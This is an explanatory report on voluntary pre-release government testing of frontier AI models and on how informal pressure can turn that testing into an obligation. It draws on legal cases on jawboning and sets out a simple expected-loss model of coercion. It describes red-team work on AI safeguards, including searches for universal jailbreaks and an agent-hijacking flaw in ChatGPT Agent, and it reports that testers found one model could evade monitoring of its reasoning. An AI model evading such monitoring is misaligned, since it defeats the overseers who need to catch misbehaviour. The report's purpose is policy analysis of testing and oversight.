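# Voluntary Frontier AI Testing Under Informal Government Pressure

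## How voluntary government testing of AI models works

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Two examples from September 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, general-purpose systems that write software, reason about laboratory problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Those abilities are useful to security engineers and virologists, but also to people who want to hack into a bank or grow a pathogen. The American and British governments therefore ask developers to let official testers examine new models before the public can use them. This testing, called pre-release evaluation, covers a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing them.

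No US federal statute requires developers to take part in testing. Testing takes place under agreements between the companies and a body in the Commerce Department, and both sides call it voluntary. How voluntary it is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The government that asks for the models also controls exports and buys a great deal of software, which could give it leverage over developers.

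### Who does the testing

AI companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model). Outside testers add to that work.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help the companies secure their systems. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, has a newer role. Under Executive Order 14409, its director sets a classified benchmark for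 cyber capability and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises this overlap.

Private evaluators also test models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research. Irregular, a security company, tests how far new models get in attacking real software and hardware. Like government testers, private evaluators need the developer's consent.

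### One evaluation from start to finish

Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in the lead-up to the launches of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and the model GPT-5. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testing in enough detail to follow, though it is OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI began by giving the testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. It also let them read the reasoning of the separate AI monitor that checks for dangerous requests. It switched off some protections on request so that the testers could probe one layer at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

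A tester who has only the public product, as an ordinary attacker does, learns how often the model refuses but little about what it could do if it stopped refusing. With the unprotected version, the tester can measure the capability itself, then add the safeguards back and see how much work it takes to reach that capability despite them. Anthropic used much the same method. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave US and UK government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with live scores from its classifiers, the filters that flag harmful exchanges.

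UK AISI's experts then looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. They would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would try again, with meetings roughly every week. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that by the end a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags along the way that the company would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

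That evaluation tested safeguards, but others measure dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test for biology, which has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. Because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct, which was 63.11%. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests because it judges biological threats to be potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses their results to rate the model's biological and chemical capability together.

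Testers measure cyber capability by building a simulated computer network and telling the model to attack it. UK AISI has one that takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, which no model had done before, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Scores also rose in Irregular's tests on real products, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34, though Astra never broke a fully hardened target. All these scores are minimum estimates of what the models can do, because a tester with more time or a better way of prompting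 the model might get higher ones.

Testers report problems directly to the developer. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and then attacked the released version, finding two flaws in July 2025. Its team first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

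Officials learn from the tests as well. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who may take part in evaluations and give feedback. The public mostly sees what the developer chooses to put in a system card or a blog post.

After testing, the company decides whether to launch the model. Under these arrangements, outside testers can warn the company but cannot block a release. In Astra's case, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. UK AISI had examined whether a human or machine overseer could still catch Astra misbehaving by reading its reasoning. It found capabilities that could help the model evade such monitoring, but its testing time was limited and it could not complete the work on how the model acted in longer tasks. OpenAI published those limitations and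 released the model. Anthropic treats outside testers' views as one input to its launch decisions.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined how often warnings led to action, using 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Only one case, from a slightly wider set of 211 findings, involved binding action by a government. The 154 findings may include flaws that companies repaired without saying so. The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, for example, is known only because OpenAI chose to write about it. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has made an unannounced repair.

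### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

NIST announced the first two agreements on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

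The Biden administration created the institute. The Trump administration could easily have let the agreements lapse, but it kept the testing and changed the institute's name and rationale. In June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and turned the institute into CAISI. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to study foreign AI systems and work with other parts of the department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

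On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. All five major American frontier developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

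Most public information about the terms comes from these announcements. The 2026 agreements provide for testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing. They also support testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified role Lutnick described a year earlier. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it is unclear from this wording whether the agreements require it. NIST's announcement does not specify how long CAISI has for a test, whether a company must wait for the results before launching, what CAISI may publish, or how either side can end the arrangement. NIST also did not explain what changed in the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements beyond the policies they now reflect.

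### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Testing can be voluntary in that a company has no legal duty to join, is free to leave after joining, or can refuse without being penalized. One of these can easily be true without the others, and arguments about whether testing is "really" voluntary are often about which one matters.

Congress has passed no law requiring developers to submit their models to CAISI. In May 2026, CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills that would grant it, but none had become law.

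The best evidence that developers are free to leave voluntary testing comes from Britain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The British government did not criticise the company and stressed that the two still worked closely together. A developer with an established relationship could therefore skip a round of testing, and no penalty has come to light. Anthropic has not explained its decision. It did give comparable American organisations access, and according to TNW's summary of the report, British officials believed the company was falling into line with the Trump administration. One withheld model is weak evidence of a policy, but if the officials were right, Anthropic withheld it partly because it felt less free to go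 against the US government.

Freedom from penalty is the hardest to check, because the text of an agreement cannot establish it. It depends on how officials treat companies that refuse, or on how companies believe officials would treat them. The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the export-control bureau. Developers had reason to notice this after the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, though the arrangement does not prove a threat.

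### Persuasion, inducement and coercion

Suppose an official wants a reluctant developer to sign a testing agreement. There are several ways to go about it.

Persuasion means giving the company reasons without changing its options. For example, an official might show the developer a jailbreak that CAISI found in a released product and argue that earlier access would have let CAISI find it before release.

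Inducement means offering a company a benefit it would not otherwise receive. The official might promise that developers who sign will get classified briefings on how foreign hackers use AI. A company that declines gets no briefings but is no worse off than before.

Coercion means threatening to make a company worse off if it refuses to sign a testing agreement. For example, an official might tell a developer that its export licences will stall until it signs. The coercion is informal when the pressure comes from the threat and no rule or order requires the company to sign.

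Whether government pressure is an inducement or a threat depends on the company's starting position. Offering a new government contract to companies that join is an inducement, while taking an existing contract away from companies that don't is a threat, even if the contracts are worth the same. Real cases are often harder to classify because a company may have good reason to expect a contract it does not yet hold.

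An agreement alone does not show that a company was coerced, because developers also benefit from testing. Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, and it would otherwise have had to pay for comparable expertise, if it could have found any. Companies also have commercial motives. In SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Ronald Lewis of the software-security company Black Duck observes that taking part signals responsibility and increases demand for security products. A company's praise for the arrangement is weak evidence that it joined willingly, because a company under pressure would have good reason to sound just as pleased.

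The timing of the May 2026 agreements also doesn't establish whether government pressure led Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to sign. The agreements came one day after press reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models, and those reports may have given the companies more reason to reach a deal. But the companies had presumably been negotiating for some time before the reports appeared, and a firm that expects compulsory testing might sign early to help shape it.

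## How a threat turns a request into an obligation

Without any threat, a developer that signs a testing agreement gets expert help with its safeguards and perhaps some goodwill. It also gives up engineers' time, may have to launch later, and takes some risk that an unprotected copy of its model leaks. Let b be the total value of the gains and c the total value of the losses, including that risk. If b is at least as large as c, the developer signs willingly.

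If b is smaller than c, the company would rather refuse, but it may worry about how officials would react. Let L be the loss it would suffer if they retaliated, and let Δp ("delta p") be the amount by which refusing raises the probability of retaliation. The company signs because of the threat when

b < c ≤ b + Δp × L

The product Δp × L is the expected loss from refusing. If it is smaller than the gap between c and b, the company refuses.

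An illustrative company with b = $20 million and c = $60 million loses a net $40 million by signing. If retaliation would cost it $2 billion, a 2-percentage-point rise in the risk of retaliation is enough to make it sign, because 2% of $2 billion is $40 million. If retaliation would cost only $200 million, the risk has to rise by 20 points.

The law professor Bambauer (2024), in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, also measures an official's power by how bad the outcome would be and how likely the official is to bring it about. His example of an unlikely but severe outcome is a law forcing the sale of a platform such as TikTok. He notes that small penalties can work too if the official is nearly certain to impose them and can keep doing so, as with a stream of demands for documents.

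Δp is the probability of punishment if a company refuses minus the probability if it signs. If officials are just as likely to punish companies that sign, refusing adds no risk, and the threat has no force however large L is. The relevant probabilities are the ones executives believe, so a company that wrongly expects retaliation will sign anyway, and an official whom nobody believes will get nothing. The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $40 million. If a $2 billion loss would bankrupt a company, the company would probably pay more than $40 million to avoid the risk, so it might give in sooner than the formula predicts.

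### What makes a company easier to push

When the feared penalty is an export restriction, L rises with foreign sales. Suppose a restriction would wipe out half of a developer's foreign revenue for a year. A developer earning $4 billion abroad would lose $2 billion, and one earning $400 million would lose $200 million. These are the two cases above, so the developer with ten times the foreign revenue agrees to testing at one-tenth the probability of a restriction.

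Federal contracts work similarly, but the contract may be the smaller part of the loss. If the government excludes a supplier, private companies that do government work may drop that supplier too. Suppose the contract is worth $200 million and those companies' business is worth $600 million. L is then $800 million, and the rise in risk needed to compel the company falls from 20 points to 5.

A pending share listing adds time pressure. Investors pay for years of expected earnings, so a dispute that endangers those earnings lowers the share price immediately, even if the company would win in court a year later. A developer hoping to raise $20 billion would raise $1 billion less if a public dispute with the government cut its share price by 5%. It could delay the sale, but that would be expensive too. An official who wanted something from the company would have the most leverage in the weeks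 before the listing.

When competitors agree to testing, a reluctant developer may become willing to join, but it also becomes easier to pressure if it still refuses. If every competitor delays its launches for testing, a developer loses less by delaying its own, so c falls. Customers may also start to expect government testing, so b rises. Either change can make a reluctant company willing. But a holdout (a developer that declines an arrangement its competitors have joined) also faces a greater risk of being singled out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that officials will make an example of one company, chosen at random from those that refuse. If five companies refuse, each faces a 2% risk, but a lone holdout faces the full 10%. With L at $400 million and the same $40 million gap, the threat would compel the lone holdout to sign, but none of the five. Officials may therefore not need to threaten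 anyone at first if they can persuade the willing companies to sign before the others.

### Threats that no one states

An official who tells a company to "sign or lose your export licence" creates evidence of the threat. Saying nothing about licences is safer for the official and often just as effective, provided the company knows that the government has wide discretion over them.

The Supreme Court once struck down a city ordinance that let the mayor grant or deny newspapers' applications, because it gave every newspaper a reason to please the mayor in advance. A newspaper might, for example, endorse the mayor for re-election. The Court rejected the city's argument that no newspaper could sue until the mayor had denied its application. A mayor could deny an application on a pretext, and the newspaper would have "no way of proving that the decision was unconstitutionally motivated", in the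 Court's words, quoted in the Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff*. A developer whose export licence stalls without explanation is in much the same position, because it cannot tell whether its refusal to sign had anything to do with the delay.

A vague threat also leaves the company to guess the penalty. If an official names the penalty, the company's lawyers can estimate its cost and check whether the official has the authority to impose it. If the official says only that the White House would be disappointed, the lawyers have to consider everything the White House could do. A cautious company may imagine something worse than any official had planned. Vagueness also has a drawback for officials, because a bolder company may miss the hint or pretend to have missed it.

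Companies often give in to fairly mild pressure. The law professor Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, attributes this to their incentives and their relationships with the people applying the pressure. She writes about pressure to suppress speech, but the reasoning also applies to testing. An AI developer deals with the same government repeatedly, over exports, contracts and its next model, and a quarrel over one request could affect all the others.

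### Borrowed powers

Officials can also threaten to use powers that belong to someone else. Lawyers call it jawboning when officials use requests, criticism or threats in place of law. In one of the best-known cases, which Lakier recounts, President John F. Kennedy used the threat of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts, neither of which was a price control, to hold steel companies to an agreement not to raise prices in the early 1960s.

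Rhode Island's book commission had much less power than a president, who can direct the departments that would carry out a threat. The commission reviewed books and magazines and advised distributors when it thought one was obscene or unsuitable for minors. It could not prosecute anyone, but according to Bambauer, its letters reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution to the attorney general. Police officers usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done in response. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was an unlawful system of censorship.

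CAISI cannot deny an export licence either, but it belongs to the same department as the bureau that can. Whether this gives CAISI leverage depends on how likely the bureau is to act on its complaints. Bambauer points out that each step between the person making a threat and the penalty makes the penalty less likely. If refusing raises the chance that CAISI complains by 20 percentage points, and the bureau acts on one complaint in ten, Δp is only 2 points. That is still enough to compel the illustrative company with $2 billion at stake, but not the one with $200 million.

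### One example can move an industry

In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), set out four "Internet Freedoms" that broadband companies should respect, though no rule required them to. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Within a month the company settled and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) argues that the rest of the industry took the settlement as a warning. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who supported Powell's policy, made a similar point to the Senate in 2006.

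The case changed other companies' estimates of Δp, even though a $15,000 payment would not frighten a large broadband company. Those companies now knew that the chairman would act on a speech. They had also seen a company settle a claim that it might well have beaten, since courts later found repeatedly that the FCC lacked the authority to issue rules of that kind. Officials can influence many companies with one investigation, because every company that hears about it revises its estimate of the risk.

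Officials sometimes plan to follow one agreement with others. When the Trump administration settled with Columbia University, it intended to seek comparable agreements with other universities, according to *Regulation by Deal Comes to Higher Ed* (2025). Lakier thinks that successful pressure campaigns also encourage officials to try more of them.

However, Anthropic had been in the testing programme for almost two years when the government restricted exports of two of its models in June 2026. Other developers could conclude from this example that L was large, but not that signing would protect them.

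### Noah's critique and Wu's defence

The law professor Lars Noah called the practice "administrative arm-twisting" in a 1997 article. He considers it an "intractable problem" because officials with this much discretion are hard to control. His later work on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Brito summarises, explains why companies find it hard to resist. The FDA sends a company a warning letter alleging a violation and setting a deadline. In some cases it has also advised government purchasers not to deal with the company until the matter is settled. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so the company usually complies. If it goes to court instead, the FDA argues that there is nothing to review yet because a warning letter is not a final decision.

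Much of this applies to AI testing. A developer that signs under pressure has no order to appeal against, and its own signature is evidence that it agreed. Its position is worse than the drug company's in one respect, because a warning letter at least cites the law the company has supposedly broken, whereas no statute requires developers to submit to testing. But the FDA's power comes from the government's dominance as a buyer, and a developer that sells mostly to private customers at home could afford to lose its federal business. Noah's argument is therefore strongest for companies that export heavily or depend on contractors. It also leaves open whether the testing is worthwhile, since officials can use an uncontrolled power to get something good.

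In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends agencies' use of threats in industries that are changing quickly, where the facts are unclear, but argues that threats are much harder to justify in settled ones. An agency that writes a rule too early may lock in a mistake for years and then spend more years defending it in court. If it does nothing, companies will set the industry's practices without public input. A threat is fast and can be useful even before the agency knows all the facts. In Wu's view, the agency can usually withdraw it if it proves unnecessary. One of his examples is a set of letters from the Federal Trade Commission to clothing retailers about "bamboo" fabric that the agency suspected was rayon.

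Brito replies that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking. He argues that officials who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to make a good threat, and that mistakes do more harm in a fast-moving industry. Wu says that companies are free to ignore threats, but Brito answers that threats are meant to change what companies do, so they can't be both harmless and effective. He also doubts that officials readily withdraw threats, since they have reputations to protect. His main example of the damage is the maker of Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy that some children swallowed. The company changed its labels and cooperated with the Consumer Product Safety Commission on a voluntary recall, yet by his account the commission's threats eventually drove it out of business.

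Frontier AI supports Wu's argument about as well as any case could. In spring 2026, the success rate of Anthropic's models on UK AISI's simulated cyberattack doubled in a month. A regulation that took a year to write would have described models nobody was using any more. Brito's alternatives are also weaker here than they were for broadband, because measuring what an unreleased model can do requires access to it, which a public inquiry does not provide.

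The uncertainty Wu describes is a good reason to leave the content of the tests flexible, since nobody knows which capability will matter next year, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the duty to provide access unwritten. "Give the testers your model before you release it" is a simple rule that would not go out of date when the models improved. Wu also wants threats to bring the public's interests into a young industry, and a threat made in a private meeting is a poor way to do that.

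### The shadow of hierarchy

Some threats are warnings that the legislature will act. Political scientists say that companies regulate themselves "in the shadow of hierarchy" when they do so because the state could otherwise impose rules on them. They claim that self-regulation works when legislation is a credible alternative and tends to fail when it isn't. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes how officials warn internet companies that new or stricter rules will follow unless they change their behaviour, and how the warning can achieve the officials' goal even if no rule follows.

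The participation inequality can also describe the threat of legislation, with L as what the new law would cost the company and Δp as the amount by which refusing makes the law more likely. Unlike retaliation, which hits the holdout, a law affects every company, including those that cooperated, so each is tempted to leave cooperation to the others. If a law would cost each of five developers $500 million, and one developer's refusal made it 4 percentage points more likely, that developer would count only its own $20 million in expected losses and ignore the $80 million it imposed on the others. With a $40 million gap to cover, it would refuse. The threat of legislation works best when companies can act together, or when one is so large that its behaviour decides whether the law passes.

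A threat of legislation can also be too credible to motivate companies. If they think Congress will never act, they have no reason to join. If they think Congress will act whatever they do, Δp is again close to zero, and they might as well save their money or spend it on lobbying over the details. Self-regulation should be most attractive when a law is possible but avoidable. Developers may have been in that position in May 2026, when mandatory review was under discussion but not yet law.

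A warning about legislation is also easier to defend than a threat to hold up a licence, because legislators have to debate a bill in public and vote on it, and the companies can challenge the result in court. Álvarez Ugarte worries that the warning may replace this process. If every company complies, there is no vote and no law for the companies to challenge.

### Signs that an agreement was coerced

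Outsiders rarely hear what officials say to companies in private, so they have to judge from what they can see. A company's reaction is not much help compared with some other evidence because, as Bambauer observes, a timid company will give in to ordinary criticism and a tough one may resist an obvious threat. He would ask how a reasonable company would have reacted. Courts have their own tests for when persuasion becomes unconstitutional coercion.

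Timing is one piece of evidence that a threat led a company to agree. If a company refuses for months and then signs two days after officials open an investigation, it probably signed because of the investigation. Timing is weaker evidence when negotiations were already under way, as may have been the case with the May 2026 agreements.

Linking a request to a penalty is stronger evidence that the request is really an obligation, especially if the penalty concerns an unrelated issue. If the government lifts a restriction on the day a company signs, the two are probably connected. The link is less suspicious when the penalty addresses the same danger as the testing. For example, a government might reasonably restrict exports of a model until someone has checked its safeguards.

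The terms of an agreement can also suggest whether a company joined willingly. Willing companies tend to agree to terms that they, or similar companies, have offered before. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given access to models without safeguards, so that access was not a new concession in 2026. Testing in classified settings looks more like a new concession, but a new term may only reflect a change in the technology.

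The most revealing evidence of whether testing is voluntary is what happens to a developer that refuses. Britain's mild response when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 suggests that testing there was voluntary, at least for an established partner. The United States has no comparable case among the five major developers because all of them signed. Full participation would be expected whether the agreements were attractive or the developers were afraid to refuse.

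### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) made a request demanding enough to test some of this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

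In public, the companies complied with only part of the request. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they did not announce a pause. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

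They may have complied more fully in private. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said that all three had. According to the report, Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. These accounts are compatible with the joint statement if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept measuring what their models could do, which neither company has confirmed.

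One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. So c was high, and something must have outweighed it, possibly b. The companies had reported the weaknesses themselves and had their own reasons to keep them from thieves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

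Fear of the NSA could also have played a part, although neither report describes a threat. The agency's director decides which models meet the classified cyber benchmark, and VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them. If he is right, a developer could fear refusing the NSA even without a threat, because the agency has influence over the developer's next release.

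The agency has since gone further and, according to Reuters, shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might let the NSA see significant findings first. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. If the companies don't know either, they must decide how much to concede without knowing whether they are allowed to refuse.

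## The federal review framework and the White House accord

Much of the NSA's influence over model releases comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order created a voluntary way for developers to show the government new models before release, in addition to their existing agreements with CAISI. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. Neither document penalizes companies that do not take part.

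Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the reduction "a minor win" for the industry and said the order was otherwise much the same as the draft. He added that people still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

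The order was also a change of course for Trump. On his first day back in office, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which set requirements for developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the reversal "a full circle" and notes that he signed the new order without a public ceremony.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work.

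A model that reaches a certain threshold on the test is a "covered frontier model". The test measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting others in the Department of War, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The Commerce Department is not on that list, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the decision. The agencies did have to consult Commerce, through NIST, when they designed the system. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold, but the NSA's director has most of that power anyway, because the director controls the threshold and it is secret. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its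 next model is covered.

If the answer is yes, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to trusted partners. The company and the government together choose these partners, organisations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, might use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before hackers could use it to find them.

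The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 October could pass it to partners on 31 October, but the order does not limit how long partners may have it before the public does, so the company could lose more than a month of sales. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order does not require the company to wait for the government's approval.

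Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but they can still use their powers under other laws, such as export controls. A later clause expressly preserves those powers. The White House fact sheet released with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the words "in this section", which makes the disclaimer sound broader than it is.

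A standard clause at the end also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. If the government kept a model for 45 days or was careless with it, the developer could not sue under the order. The developer would need another legal basis, such as a signed agreement with binding terms.

### The unpublished framework

Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by July the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. The 60 days ran out on 1 August, and a White House official said soon afterwards that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained,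 who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a group of invited companies. Semafor reported that the staff told the companies the administration would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in the month to promote it. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so keeping the framework private was the administration's choice. The official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

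Public information about the terms comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke anonymously for Axios' *Scoop*. They said the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) to themselves, if those models have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and it is unclear how these terms fit with the order's cyber threshold. The vagueness matters most to companies just behind the leaders. The developer of the third-best model might not know whether it is covered, and the answer could change when a rival releases a better one. The framework will probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

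The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. This leaves a large safety gap. A developer that finds a problem with a closed model can fix it or take it offline, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

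During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. These precautions reduce the risk that someone steals the model, which is one of the main drawbacks of taking part. Logs cannot undo a theft, but they may deter one or help investigators find the thief.

Officials encouraged companies to submit model versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. The results would then apply to what customers get, but the company would have little time to fix serious problems. At the roughly weekly pace of UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, a 30-day review would allow about four rounds of attack and repair.

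Officials from several offices would share the review. This could bring in more expertise than CAISI or the NSA has alone. But it might also leave a developer unsure whose objections count, and no single office would be accountable for a bad decision.

### Joining, declining and being left out

A developer that joins the framework gets the government's judgement of whether its model is covered, testing by people with access to classified information, and a say in who receives the model first. It may also find new customers, because the order directs officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. In return, it gives up time and some control over early access, and hands over its most valuable product before earning anything from it.

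It is unknown what would happen to a developer that refused to take part. The order contains no penalty, and no major American developer is known to have turned down the framework. VandeHei's report of rejected models suggests that officials sometimes do more than give advice, but it is unclear whether those models were in the framework. Developers worried about rejection would have a reason not to submit their models if officials could stop only submitted ones, but the review would be hard to call voluntary if officials could stop withheld models too.

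Some companies may stay out of the framework without having refused to join. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that firms missing from the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. If officials treated these companies' absence as defiance, they would be punishing them for not accepting terms the companies had never seen.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon followed a route much like the one in the order. Google announced the model on 30 September. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google was also voluntarily giving the US government early access. This is weak evidence that the framework was working, because Google DeepMind had already agreed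 in May to let CAISI test its models before release. Google also had its own reason to hold the model back, which was to keep it away from hackers.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general. Trump prefers that term, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

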